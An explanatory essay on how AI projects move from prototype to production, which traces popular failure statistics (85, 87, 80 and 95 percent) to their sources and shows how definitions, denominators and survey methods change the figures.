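# Why few AI projects reach production, and what happens when software engineering practice is applied to AI-based systems

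## What it means for an AI project to reach production

Many organisations start AI projects that never come into daily use. Consultancies, software vendors and newspapers have published failure rates ranging from about 50 to 95 percent. Software engineers have argued that these projects would go better if their teams worked as other software teams do, with written requirements, tests, controlled releases and monitoring afterwards. How far either claim holds depends first on what counts as a successful project.

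The projects covered here build AI-based systems, which are software products that combine at least one learned model with ordinary, hand-written code. A banking app with a built-in fraud detector is an example. Such a system is in production when it is routinely used in real work and someone is responsible for keeping it running. Published failure rates often measure something other than whether a system reaches production in this sense.

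### Coded and learned behaviour

In ordinary software, people decide what the program should do, write that down and then code it. For example, a company that wants its customers to pay on time might decide to send a reminder once an invoice is thirty days overdue. A programmer turns this rule into a line of code that compares two dates, and anyone who can read the line knows what the program will do with any invoice. If that differs from the rule, the code has a bug.

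Suppose the company would rather write to customers before they are late, and only to those who are likely to be. Nobody knows a rule for predicting who will pay late, so a data scientist gathers several thousand old invoices. For each one, she records what the company knew when it sent the bill (x), such as the amount, the customer's trade and past payments, and whether the customer paid late or on time (y). She picks a type of formula f with adjustable numbers θ, and an algorithm searches for the values of θ that minimize the average error over the n examples, (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ), where the loss L measures how far a prediction is from what happened. The result is a trained model. People wrote the search code, but the model's behaviour comes from the invoices. *Software Engineering for AI-Based Systems* (Martínez-Fernández, Bogner and colleagues, 2021), a review of 248 studies, treats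 this as the basic difference from traditional software.

The model will be wrong about some invoices even if nobody has made a mistake, so the company has to decide what error rate it will accept and estimate the model's rate on a sample. If customers' habits change, the error rate changes too, even though the code is the same. *Declarative Machine Learning Systems* (2021) contrasts machine learning with databases, where programmers can change how data is stored without rewriting the applications that use it. In machine learning, a change in the size or distribution of the data leads to changes in the application code.

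The contrast is slightly less sharp for products built on general-purpose models (large pretrained models that a company usually buys or downloads). The developer again writes text, now as plain-language instructions, but how the model responds still comes from examples, which its supplier chose. An AI agent, as the term is used here, is a system in which such a model takes several steps and uses tools to finish a task. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that 70 percent of the working agents it studied relied on instructions to an off-the-shelf model, with no further training.

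### The seven phases of the life cycle

Engineers call the sequence of work needed to build a learned component the machine-learning life cycle. *Large Language Models in the Data Science Lifecycle* (2025) notes that no version of it is universally accepted. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues, 2024) uses seven phases, which it traces to CRISP-DM, an older industry process model. *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2025) uses the same seven.

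The first stage is problem understanding and requirements. The team learns how the business works, finds out who has a stake in the system and writes down what it should achieve. For the invoices, the team asks what counts as late, what a clerk will do with a prediction, and how many needless reminders customers will put up with.

During data collection, the team gathers relevant records from wherever they are stored. It must check that the records represent the cases the system will handle, and that the company can use them legally and ethically.

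Data pre-processing turns those records into a form an algorithm can use. The team removes inconsistent entries, deals with missing values, labels examples with the right answer where the records lack it, converts categories into numbers, and selects the input variables.

Model creation and training is the search described above, in which someone chooses an algorithm, gives it starting settings and runs it on part of the data.

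Model evaluation uses another part of the data, which the algorithm has not seen, to detect a model that has only memorised its training examples. The team might check what share of the late invoices the model flagged, and what share of the flagged invoices were actually late.

Model deployment connects the model to the systems where people will use it, here the billing software, and provides the computing capacity to run it at full volume.

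Model monitoring continues for as long as the system runs. Its main purpose is to detect drift, which is a change in live data, or in what the data mean, that makes the model less accurate.

Practitioners in Kalinowski and colleagues' survey reported that only about 16 percent of a project's effort goes into creating and training the model, while pre-processing takes the largest share, at 18 percent. A well-known version of the life cycle from Microsoft has nine phases because it splits pre-processing into cleaning, labelling and the design of input variables. *AI Lifecycle Models Need To Be Revised* (2020), based on interviews at a financial technology firm, adds a feasibility study, documentation and an assessment of the model's risk.

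The phases do not always happen in the order listed. A team exploring its data may find too little signal to meet the business need, or may build several models and learn that none can be accurate enough without new data. In either case the team returns to an earlier phase, which is why *Declarative Machine Learning Systems* treats the whole process as a loop.

### From idea to financial return

A phase is a kind of work, while a stage is how far a project has come, measured by what the team has built and who relies on it. A prototype may go through the first five phases in two weeks, and a system in production goes through all seven repeatedly.

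*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives the most complete definitions of the stages, adapted from a scale that NASA uses for spacecraft technology. The adapted scale has ten levels, from 0 to 9, with a review at the end of each, and a system's overall level is that of its least mature part. Most company projects start partway up the scale because they use existing methods.

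An idea is a proposal with, at most, a view on whether suitable data exist. A prototype is a first working version, built to see whether the idea is feasible. In Lavin and colleagues' scheme, programmers write prototype code that they expect to be reworked or thrown away later. A proof of concept is a small test of whether the model can do the task, usually on past or selected data. Lavin and colleagues place it after the prototype, require real data, and want the team to start measuring things a user would notice, such as the number of false alarms near the top of a list.

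The gap between a working research prototype and a product is known in technology development as the valley of death. Managers must find money and engineers to rewrite the prototype to product standard and connect it to existing systems. Before release, the team may run the model in shadow mode, feeding it live data without acting on its output. A pilot goes further by testing the system in a limited trial with real users or live data. In production, the system is in routine use, and scaling extends it to many more teams, sites or business units. The project makes a financial return only if the gains exceed the costs.

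Sources don't use these terms this consistently. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a survey of 3,235 senior managers, groups pilots and test cases as "experiments". Pan and colleagues asked respondents to choose between separate, careful definitions of a pilot and of active production, and counted both as "deployed". That is reasonable for a study of how engineers build working agents, but it means "deployed" includes systems whose owners have not yet committed to them. Their questionnaire also has a single answer for all retired systems, whether they served users for years or were cancelled as prototypes.

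People have used "failure" for missing almost any of these stages, but most often they mean that a project stopped before production. S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) reports that 46 percent of projects were dropped between proof of concept and production. An earlier S&P Global (2025) summary of the same survey describes the same 46 percent as dropped before "broad adoption", which is closer to scaling. Some systems reach production but do not stay there, and Gartner (2025), an IT research and consulting firm, has asked which organisations keep AI projects running for three years or more. In a survey of people who manage IT infrastructure, Gartner (2026) counted a use case as a full success only if it met expectations of financial return. It found that 28 percent of use cases were full successes, 20 percent failed outright, and about half were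 in neither group.

The definition of success can change within a single document. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) write in the summary of *The GenAI Divide*, a report from a project at MIT, that 5 percent of organisations got a specialised generative AI tool into production. Their chart labels the same 5 percent "successfully implemented", which they define as having a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit, and they derive a 95 percent failure rate from it. Estrada (2025), covering the report for *Fortune*, described the 5 percent as pilots that achieve rapid revenue growth. A tool that staff use every day is in production, but it could fail Estrada's test if the time it saves doesn't increase revenue.

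The stage at which counting starts matters just as much, and a production rate means little unless its author states that stage. Gartner (2022) reported that on average 54 percent of AI projects made it from pilot to production. Gartner (2024) gave 48 percent for AI projects in general, and an average of eight months from prototype to production. The lower figure may not reflect a decline, because it could include projects that never became pilots. If 89 percent of prototypes become pilots and 54 percent of pilots reach production, then 48 percent of prototypes reach production.

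Not every project that stops is a failure in the everyday sense. Lavin and colleagues say that companies commonly pause projects that have passed the proof-of-concept review, either to wait for a better time or to move the technology into another project. A proof of concept that shows in six weeks that the data cannot support the task has saved the company the cost of finding out later, but a production rate counts it the same as a system that collapsed on release.

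### Projects, organisations and thresholds

Even with both stages fixed, progress from prototype to production can be measured in several ways. Suppose firm i builds nᵢ prototypes and brings sᵢ of them into production, so that its own rate is rᵢ = sᵢ/nᵢ. The rate per project is the total number of prototypes brought into production by all firms, divided by the total number built. The rate per organisation is the plain average of the rᵢ, so a firm with five prototypes counts as much as one with five hundred. The third measure is the share of organisations whose rᵢ is at or above some threshold.

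Imagine ten firms. Eight of them each build 10 prototypes and ship 2. The other two each build 50 and ship 40.

| What is counted | Calculation | Success headline | Failure headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | (8 × 2 + 2 × 40) / (8 × 10 + 2 × 50) = 96/180 | 53% of prototypes reach production | 47% of prototypes fail |
| The average firm | (8 × 20% + 2 × 80%) / 10 | The average firm ships 32% | The average firm loses 68% |
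| Firms that ship 40% or more | 2 of 10 | 20% of firms get there | 80% of firms fall short |

The first two figures differ because, in this example, firms that build more prototypes also ship a larger share of them. The rate per project equals the average firm's rate plus a correction, which is the covariance of prototype count and rate (a measure of how far the two rise together) divided by the average number of prototypes per firm. Here the correction is 3.84/18, or 21 percentage points, which is the difference between 32% and 53%. It is zero when prototype count and rate are unrelated.

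The correlation between how many pilots a firm runs and the share it converts can also be negative. Challapally and colleagues report that large enterprises run the most pilots and convert the smallest share of them. If the eight small firms have the 80 percent rate and the two large ones have the 20 percent rate, the order of the three headline figures reverses. Then 47 percent of prototypes reach production, the average firm ships 68 percent, and 80 percent of firms clear the threshold.

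Counting the firms above a threshold also doesn't show how far each firm is from it. If the threshold were 20 percent instead of 40, all ten firms would pass in either version of the example. Deloitte found that 25 percent of respondents had moved at least 40 percent of their experiments into production. The average across all respondents could therefore be anywhere from 10 percent, if those leaders had moved exactly 40 percent and everyone else none, to just under 55 percent, if the leaders had moved all of theirs and everyone else almost 40 percent.

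One survey question can produce two of these measures. S&P Global asked respondents what percentage of their organisation's proofs of concept it abandoned before production. The average answer was 46 percent, and 42 percent of companies abandoned most of theirs. The two figures are easy to confuse, but the first is an average share of each organisation's projects and the second is a share of organisations.

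The failure rate is highest when it counts every organisation with at least one failure. All ten imaginary firms have dropped at least one project, so by this measure their failure rate is 100 percent. In Gartner's 2026 survey, 20 percent of use cases failed outright, and 57 percent of the managers reported at least one failure. These figures are consistent. If each use case had an independent one in five chance of failing, a manager with four would have a 59 percent chance of seeing at least one fail.

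Most of these rates rely on one person's estimate for a whole organisation. Kalinowski and colleagues came closer to a count by asking practitioners how many projects they had worked on and how many of those went into production, but a project would be counted twice if two people from its team responded.

Timing also distorts the count. If prototypes take eight months to reach production, a firm that starts ten a year at an even pace will have six or seven still in progress when it is surveyed. Unless the survey question excludes these projects, they lower the firm's reported production rate just as cancelled projects do.

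## Where the widely quoted failure rates come from

Most of the failure rates people quote for AI projects are one of four figures: more than 80 percent, 85 percent, 87 percent and 95 percent. None of them comes from following a group of projects and counting how many reached production. The 85 percent figure began as a forecast about wrong results. The 87 percent figure goes back to an unsourced line in a news site's account of a conference panel. RAND, an American research organisation, repeated the 80 percent figure from other people's estimates. The 95 percent figure comes from original research, but it is a share of organisations, most of which had never piloted the kind of tool in question.

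### The 85 percent forecast

In February 2018, Gartner (2018) published a survey of chief information officers in which only 4 percent had put AI to use and another 46 percent planned to. In its accompanying advice to organisations new to AI, Gartner predicted that through 2022, 85 percent of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in the data, the algorithms or the teams in charge. This prediction comes right after a survey result, that 53 percent of organisations rated their ability to exploit data as limited, so readers could mistake the 85 percent for a survey result too. Gartner gave no data or method for the prediction.

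The prediction is about erroneous outcomes, not about reaching production, and a project must produce something before its outcomes can be erroneous. Any model that predicts late payment will lead to some needless reminders. Gartner did not state how many such errors make a whole project count as erroneous, so a system could belong to the 85 percent and still be in daily use for years.

Companies with something to sell soon presented the prediction as an observed failure rate. Microsoft wrote that Gartner had "found" that 85 percent of uses of AI would fail, citing a Gartner collection of forecasts for 2019. Thomas Davenport, who has long written about business analytics, saw a white paper promoted with the line that 85 percent of AI projects fail. He reported in the International Institute for Analytics' *On AI, Deflate Both the Positive and Negative Hype* that the white paper had no data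 on failures and only cited Gartner's prediction. The white paper promoted its authors' own method of adapting language software to local markets.

Davenport's wider objection is that nobody has studied all AI projects, "or even a systematic sample of them", to see how many fail. This is the strongest argument against every figure in this section. Later surveys only partly address it because they sample managers and practitioners, not projects. The objection also applies to Davenport's own claim, in the same article, that AI "won't fail 85% of the time", which he can't know without such a sample. He accepts that some projects fail, since companies run pilots partly to learn whether the technology suits a problem.

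Gartner analyst Nick Heudecker had already used the same number for big data projects. In September 2015, Gartner predicted that through 2017, 60 percent of these projects would stall at the pilot stage and be abandoned (Gartner, 2015). Two years later, Heudecker wrote on Twitter that 60 percent had been "too conservative" and that the real rate was closer to 85 percent, according to *85% of big data projects fail* (Asay, 2017). *Why 85% of Big Data projects fail* (Axryd, 2019) repeated the figure and added that the tweet had since disappeared. By the end of that year, INFORMS (2019), a professional society for analytics and operations research, had published an article that gave 85 percent as the "actual failure rate", based on interviews with analysts in large organisations. Such interviews can show that stalled projects are common, but calculating a failure rate requires a sample of projects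 and a rule for deciding which ones failed.

There are two Gartner figures of 85 percent, one about abandoned big data projects and one about errors in AI projects, and they are easy to confuse. Some people have tried to correct the record. *Why do AI Projects Fail?*, a 2025 post on a website for project managers, traces the AI figure to the 2018 press release and points out that it was a forecast about errors. By then, the mistaken version had already been circulating for years.

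### The 87 percent article

On 19 July 2019 the technology news site VentureBeat (2019) reported on a panel at the Transform 2019 conference with Deborah Leff, chief technology officer for data science and AI at IBM, and Chris Chapo, who ran data and analytics at the clothing retailer Gap. The writer asks why "only 13% of data science projects" reach production, but gives no source for the number and does not attribute it to either speaker. Near the end, the writer passes on Chapo's tips for avoiding "becoming one of the 87%", where the 87 percent seem to be companies rather than projects.

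The two speakers spent the panel on explanations, such as weak support from leaders, and their most concrete example does not fit the statistic. Gap's data scientists had built a model to decide which clothing sizes to stock, and an engineer rewrote it in another programming language and put it to use. Four years later, two weeks before the panel, the company found that the model had been broken for three and a half years. Chapo said this happened because nobody owned it. A simple count of projects that "make it into production" would include this one as a success, unless production also required an owner.

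The article's figure might be a misremembered 13 percent from one of two older surveys, although nothing in the article points to either. In a 2017 survey by the consultant Karl Rexer, 13 percent of data scientists said their models always get deployed. In a 2015 Capgemini survey of 1,000 decision-makers, 13 percent of companies had big data projects in production. If the figure came from Rexer's survey, the remaining 87 percent would include data scientists whose models are deployed nine times out of ten.

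Later writers rounded the figure up and changed what it counted. The Next Web's *Why 90% of machine learning models never hit the market* (2021) credits VentureBeat with the finding that around 90 percent of models never reach production, and concludes that only one in ten of a data scientist's working days produces anything useful. That follows only if every project takes equally long. If nine projects stop after a month each and the tenth takes nine months, half of the team's time goes into the one that ships.

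### The 80 percent estimate and ordinary IT projects

For RAND's 2024 report *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, researchers interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why projects fail. These interviews are useful for finding causes but cannot produce a failure rate, so the report's rate comes from other estimates. *AI Apocalypse*, a trade-press account, quotes the report as stating that "by some estimates, more than 80 percent of AI projects fail", twice the "already-high rate of failure" of corporate IT projects without AI.

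Most people who repeated the figure left out the first three words. Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* attributes the 80 percent to RAND's own research and compares it with the failure rate of technology startups, which are companies, not projects. *Why AI Projects Fail*, a Milwaukee School of Engineering page for prospective students, omits a "not" and reports that AI projects fail at twice the rate of IT initiatives "that do employ AI".

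The comparison with ordinary IT projects suggests that AI is unusually difficult. If the 80 percent failure rate for AI projects is double the ordinary rate, then about 40 percent of ordinary IT projects fail, and whether they do depends on how failure is defined.

The best-known figures come from the Standish Group, a research firm that began surveying IT managers in the 1990s. Its *Chaos Report* calls a project successful if it finished on time and on budget with all the features first specified, which 16.2 percent did. Another 52.7 percent were "challenged", meaning finished and working but late, over budget and short of some features. Managers cancelled the remaining 31.1 percent during development. A project that finished late but within budget and with all its features fits none of these groups. The definitions also measure a project against its first estimate, so a team with a cautious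 manager looks better than an equally good team with an optimistic one.

Douglas Gray, in INFORMS's *Why Data Science Projects Fail* (2024), reports from the 2020 edition of the Standish series that 19 percent of IT projects met all four of their goals for scope, time, budget and quality. By contrast, IEEE Spectrum's *Why Software Fails*, a mid-2000s article by a veteran IT consultant, counts a project as failed only if its owners abandon it completely before delivery or shortly afterwards. The article uses 5 percent as a conservative failure rate and, based on the consultant's own experience, 15 to 20 percent for projects with budgets of $10 million or more.

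| What counts as failure in an ordinary IT project | Source | Rate | Twice the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned before or soon after delivery | IEEE Spectrum | 5% | 10% |
| The same, for budgets of $10 million or more | IEEE Spectrum | 15–20% | 30–40% |
| Cancelled during development | Standish Group | 31.1% | 62% |
| Missed at least one of four goals | INFORMS | 81% | Impossible |
| Cancelled or "challenged" | Standish Group | 83.8% | Impossible |

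The 80 percent figure is anywhere from sixteen times the ordinary rate to slightly below it, depending on the row. No row is close to 40 percent. The word "fail" could mean that a project was cancelled or that it fell short of the plan in some way. AI projects do much worse than other IT projects if the 80 percent refers to cancellation, but about as well if it refers to falling short of the plan.

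Failure rates for large projects can vary widely with the definition of failure. *More than 80% of AI Projects Fail, Rand Study Finds* (2024), a blog post comparing RAND's figure with older ones, reports that only 6.4 percent of US federal IT projects with labour costs of $10 million or more succeeded between 2003 and 2012. The consultant in IEEE Spectrum put the failure rate for projects of roughly that size at 15 to 20 percent. Both figures can be right, because most big projects may be neither abandoned nor delivered as planned. The blog post also gives a rule of thumb that up to 70 percent of IT projects fail in some way, and on that basis AI projects fail only slightly more often.

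There is still a good reason to expect AI projects to fail more often than others. Gray points out that building a model is a research project, which may not work, and that a successful model then becomes an ordinary software project with the usual risks. Suppose that 40 percent of ordinary software projects fail, and that the software stage of an AI project fails at the same rate. For 80 percent of AI projects to fail overall, two thirds would have to fail at the research stage, because 60 percent of the remaining third would then succeed, which is 20 percent of the total. That is possible, but none of the people who quote the 80 percent have shown it. Gray's argument supports a higher failure rate for AI projects but doesn't show how many times higher it is.

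### From the press into academic papers

Researchers have cited all four figures, usually in the first paragraphs of a paper, to explain why the problem matters. *Data Science Methodologies* (2021), published two years after VentureBeat's article, describes VentureBeat as "revealing" that 87 percent of data science projects never reach production. *A survey study of success factors in data science projects* (2022) opens with the same figure, then cites Gartner as having "reported" that 80 percent of analytics insights will fail to deliver business outcomes by 2022, a figure that was also a forecast. VentureBeat's article is also the first reference in *Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2026), seven years after the panel.

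Papers that repeat these failure rates tend to drop the hedges. *Agile System Development Lifecycle for AI Systems* (2025) quotes RAND's sentence word for word but leaves out its opening, "By some estimates". *AI Strategy* (2026) presents the estimate as something that "a RAND study found", along with a cause, that teams aim AI at targets that are too hard. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) lists RAND among its independent studies and gives the finding as "Most AI projects fail to reach production", although RAND wrote only "fail". In the reference list of *The AI Data Scientist* (2025), a note on a 2024 *Forbes* article calls the 85 percent "Gartner's 85% AI-project failure statistic".

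In most of these papers, the borrowed figure does little harm. *A survey study of success factors in data science projects* reports an original survey of 237 data professionals, and its results don't depend on the figure quoted in its first paragraph. The risk is greater when a figure serves as evidence. *The Deployment Wall*, which synthesizes other studies and has no data of its own, proposes a tool that managers can use to compare AI platforms before they spend money.

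*What Went Wrong with Data Lakes?* (2026), a paper about large stores of raw company data, collects failure rates of 60 to 90 percent from about a decade of sources. It acknowledges that the sources measure different things and that some estimates come from vendors. It still considers the figures "convergent signals" and argues that if independent sources keep reporting high failure rates, the pattern is worth investigating.

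The argument depends on the sources being independent, and many of the best-known ones aren't. The 60 and 85 percent figures for big data both come from Gartner, and the second was an analyst's revision of the first. The 90 percent in The Next Web is VentureBeat's 87 percent, rounded. There is also a selection effect, because an article reporting that most projects go reasonably well would attract fewer readers and help sell fewer solutions. Figures that measure different things also can't confirm each other. For example, a high rate of biased results would not make a high rate of cancelled projects any more likely. The more modest claim, that so many complaints justify a proper investigation, still holds, but it doesn't support any particular failure rate.

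### The 95 percent report

Challapally and colleagues produced *The GenAI Divide* in July 2025 with Project NANDA (Networked Agents and Decentralized Architecture), an MIT research initiative that develops technology to let AI agents find each other and work together. Between January and June of that year, they interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 AI initiatives that companies had made public.

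Some press coverage gave a larger sample than the report did. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, whose episode is the most detailed public criticism of the report, Estrada's article in *Fortune* gave the sample as 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, and other outlets copied those numbers. Wiblin (2026) adds that *Fortune* never corrected them. In the academic literature, *The Deployment Wall* has since repeated the figures as 150 interviews and about 350 surveys, and it describes the 300 public initiatives as "deployments".

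The 95 percent figure comes from a chart that follows organisations through three steps. It has separate bars for custom or task-specific tools, such as a system that reviews a company's contracts, and general chatbots like ChatGPT. The last two columns below are calculated by simple division.

| Type of tool | Investigated it | Piloted it | Successfully implemented it | Success among those that piloted | Success among those that investigated |
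|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom or task-specific | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% | 8% |
| General chatbot | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% | 50% |

Of every 100 organisations, 40 never looked into custom tools, 40 looked but did not run a pilot, 15 ran a pilot that did not lead to success, and 5 succeeded. The headline failure rate of 95 percent combines the first three groups. Among organisations that piloted a custom tool, one in four succeeded, so the failure rate is 75 percent. For chatbots, Challapally and colleagues give a conversion rate of about 83 percent, slightly above the 80 percent calculated from the rounded values in the bar chart.

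Counting the 80 organisations that never ran a pilot as failures makes sense only when measuring how widely firms use these tools, not when claiming, as *Fortune*'s headline does, that 95 percent of generative AI pilots are failing. The trade site Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) stayed closer to the original in its first sentence, which gives 95 percent as the share of organisations that see no return, but its headline is about investments. *Advances in Agentic AI* (2025) applies the 95 percent to AI projects of every kind, including the many that do not involve generative AI.

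Wiblin made the point about the denominator in his episode, comparing the headline to a claim that 95 percent of people on a dating app have failing marriages when most have not yet been on a date. He then made a similar mistake in the other direction by concluding that a quarter of custom applications rapidly turn a profit. The chart counts organisations, not applications, and an implementation could qualify by raising productivity without affecting profit. In the episode's written summary, over 90 percent of staff use chatbots regularly, but the report's figure is for companies whose workers do so.

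The share of pilots that succeeded is unknown, and it could be much lower than 25 percent. If each of the 20 organisations had run five pilots, and each of the 5 successful ones had a single success, then 5 pilots out of 100 would have succeeded, and *Fortune*'s headline would happen to be correct. Challapally and colleagues' interview questions included how many pilots each organisation had launched since January 2024 and how many of those it had deployed at scale, but they did not publish the totals needed to calculate the share.

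The definition of success also varies. The chart's note defines it as a "marked and sustained" effect, but the summary describes the 5 percent as pilots "extracting millions in value" and the other 95 percent of organisations as getting "zero return". In the appendix, success means deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance indicators, and the authors measured the financial effect six months after the pilot. A tool that saves one department $50,000 a year would meet the appendix's definition but not the summary's.

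"Zero return" is the hardest of these to defend. Organisations that never tried a custom tool can't have lost money on one, and many of them use chatbots. The strict definition in the chart's note applies only to task-specific tools, while for chatbots the text refers to organisations that "report deployment". The chart may therefore exaggerate the difference between the two sets of bars, because a chatbot seems to count as a success once staff have it, while a custom tool has to show an effect.

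Wiblin considers the bar for custom tools extraordinarily high because a project that breaks even or would pay off in its second year counts as a failure. He is right that the effect had to be large, but users or executives only had to remark on it, and the authors do not describe any check against company accounts.

Timing also lowers the success rate. Challapally and colleagues found that large enterprises took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full implementation, so a typical enterprise pilot that began after September 2024 would still have been under way when the research ended in June 2025. They acknowledge that six months may be too short to judge complex systems and that this could understate success.

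The sample is also very small for such a precisely quoted percentage. If the 5 percent refers to the 52 interviews, as Wiblin infers, it represents two or three organisations. With 3 successes out of 52, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 16 percent. The success rate among organisations that ran a pilot is more relevant, but it is even less certain. About 10 of the 52 would have run one, and 3 successes out of 10 gives an interval from 7 to 65 percent. These calculations assume a random sample, but the organisations had agreed to talk about their AI projects and the survey respondents were attending conferences. The appendix mentions confidence intervals, yet the report prints none beside the 5 percent and describes the chart as "directionally accurate".

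Smaller inconsistencies suggest the report was written quickly. In the summary, two of eight sectors show meaningful change, but a few pages later seven of nine show little. Sales and marketing receive half of AI budgets in one sentence and about 70 percent in another. One of the four authors, Pradyumna Chari, is also the only named reviewer.

Wiblin's most serious charge concerns the authors' interests. He describes them as an MIT professor and a postdoctoral researcher who work on AI agent frameworks, a Microsoft product manager for AI agents, and the founder of an agent startup. Their report blames failed pilots on tools that cannot remember or learn, recommends agents as the remedy, and names NANDA among the technologies that will support them. It also warns that companies are running out of time to act. The acknowledgements disclose the connection with NANDA, but the report doesn't present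 it as a conflict of interest. These interests don't make the interviews false, but they matter because the authors chose the most alarming available reading of an ambiguous chart.

In December 2025 Kimberly Allen, MIT's executive director of media relations, confirmed that MIT researchers had taken part in the work but described the report as unpublished and not peer reviewed. As far as MIT knew, nobody had submitted it for review. By then the figure had been circulating for four months and, according to Wiblin, had contributed to a fall in US technology shares.

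### Bought and built tools

The report's second most quoted finding is that companies do better when they buy AI tools than when they build them. Challapally and colleagues write that tools from outside partners reached deployment about 67 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent for tools built in-house. Employees also used the outside tools nearly twice as much.

The authors sensibly caution that the numbers are what interviewees reported about their own organisations, and that companies that choose a partner may differ from those that build, for example in technical skill or in negotiating with suppliers. If the firms that buy are better organised to begin with, they might have succeeded with their own tools too.

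More basically, the two rates are hard to reconcile with the funnel. If some projects succeed 67 percent of the time and the rest 33 percent, the overall rate must be at least 33 percent, yet only 25 percent of the organisations that piloted a custom tool succeeded. The report does not explain the difference. Perhaps "deployment" is an easier test than a marked and sustained effect, or a few organisations ran many successful pilots.

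The percentages in the chart that accompanies the comparison may instead be the shares of all deployed tools that companies had bought or built, rather than success rates. The column is headed "% of Deployments", and the bars of 66 and 33 percent add up to almost 100. If so, the gap in success rates would be wider than twofold, because the authors saw far more attempts to build than to buy. For example, if 100 purchases and 300 in-house projects led to 66 bought and 33 built deployments, purchases would have succeeded 66 percent of the time and in-house projects 11 percent of the time, a sixfold difference.

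Challapally and colleagues clearly mean success rates, so the label may only be a careless choice of words. But a success rate is the number of deployments divided by the number of attempts, and they state that they "lack precise data on total initiative volumes". The finding that partnerships do better is plausible, and companies can treat it as a hint worth testing, but the ratio of two to one should have little influence on a decision about whether to build.

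### Forecasts for generative AI and agents

Gartner has continued to publish such forecasts, and two recent ones are already being quoted as failure rates. In July 2024 it predicted that companies would abandon at least 30 percent of generative AI projects after the proof of concept by the end of 2025. MSOE lists poor data quality and unclear business value among the common reasons. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a paper on why organisations drop AI systems or decide against building them, cites the press release under its original title, which begins "Gartner Predicts", so readers can see that it is a forecast. The paper's reference list also includes *Fortune*'s headline about the 95 percent, which gives no similar indication of what kind of figure it is.

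The deadline passed almost a year ago, but it is still unclear whether the prediction came true. Checking it would mean counting how many generative AI projects that had completed a proof of concept were dropped by 31 December 2025. The nearest available figure is S&P Global's average of 46 percent dropped before production. This is well above the forecast, but it rests on managers' estimates and was published before the deadline.

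The forecast was also cautious by Gartner's own standards. Gartner's production rate from the same year was 48 percent, which left 52 percent of AI projects dropped or unfinished. By comparison, a loss of "at least 30 percent" would be an ordinary result, or even a good one. Because the forecast said "at least", it would also be correct whether companies abandoned 35 percent of projects or 90 percent.

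In June 2025 Gartner similarly predicted that companies would cancel more than 40 percent of AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate control of risks. That deadline is still a year away. The prediction will be hard to check even then, because many agent projects will be too new to have been cancelled.

*Why do AI Projects Fail?* explains how Gartner's 85 percent figure came to be misinterpreted. When a reader brought up the agent forecast in the comments, Paul Boudreau, a project management consultant, replied that he hoped he would not end up having to explain why 40 percent of agent projects fail.

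## Surveys of how many projects get through

Surveys are better evidence than forecasts because the people answering have watched some of their own projects succeed or fail. In most surveys that cover the share of projects reaching production, the figure is between about 30 and 55 percent, much higher than the popular failure rates suggest. However, the organisers differ in where they start counting and whom they ask, and nearly all rely on estimates.

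### Managers' estimates

Gartner (2022) surveyed 699 people online in late 2021. They worked in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom, for organisations that had deployed AI or planned to within three years. On average, they reported that 54 percent of AI projects went from pilot to production. Gartner's figure from 2019 was 53 percent.

The average had fallen to 48 percent by the fourth quarter of 2023, when Gartner surveyed 644 people in the same three countries. The drop is probably not due to chance. Even if individual answers had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, as the academic survey described below implies, the averages of two random samples of this size would rarely differ by more than 4 points. Companies' results may have got worse, or the 48 percent may include projects that never became pilots.

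S&P Global surveyed 1,006 mid-level and senior professionals in North America and Europe in October and November 2024. Respondents whose organisations had AI in production or at the proof-of-concept stage estimated, on average, that 46 percent of proofs of concept were abandoned before production. By that estimate, at most 54 percent reached production, and fewer did if some projects were still under way.

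The same survey found that 42 percent of companies abandoned most of their projects, up from 17 percent a year before. Counting firms above a threshold can exaggerate a change in the average. If the answers follow a bell curve with the same spread in both years, an average of 46 percent with 42 percent of answers above 50 requires a standard deviation of about 20 points. With that spread, 17 percent of answers above 50 corresponds to an average of about 31 percent. On this rough estimate, the average company's abandonment rate rose by half, while the share of companies abandoning most of their projects rose to almost two and a half times its earlier level.

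A rise of 15 points in a year would still be large. S&P Global attributes it to companies rushing into generative AI. Among organisations investing in AI, the share that had put generative AI into use rose from 41 to 60 percent. The timing is consistent with this explanation, and S&P Global (2025) noted in its earlier summary that the trend had previously been downward. But S&P Global asked about AI projects of every kind, so its survey cannot show whether the abandoned projects were generative.

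In August and September 2025, Deloitte asked 3,235 senior managers in 24 countries, 1,200 of them in the United States, to estimate what percentage of their AI experiments they had moved into production to date. A quarter said 40 percent or more. As calculated earlier, the average could then be anywhere from 10 to almost 55 percent, so this result neither supports nor contradicts Gartner's. Deloitte accepted only organisations that already used at least one AI system daily, which raises the rate by excluding any firm whose pilots had all failed. Experiments still under way count as undeployed, which lowers it.

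The 25% in The News International's headline, *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026), is a share of firms, not of pilots. The share of pilots that reach production could be less than half or more than twice that figure.

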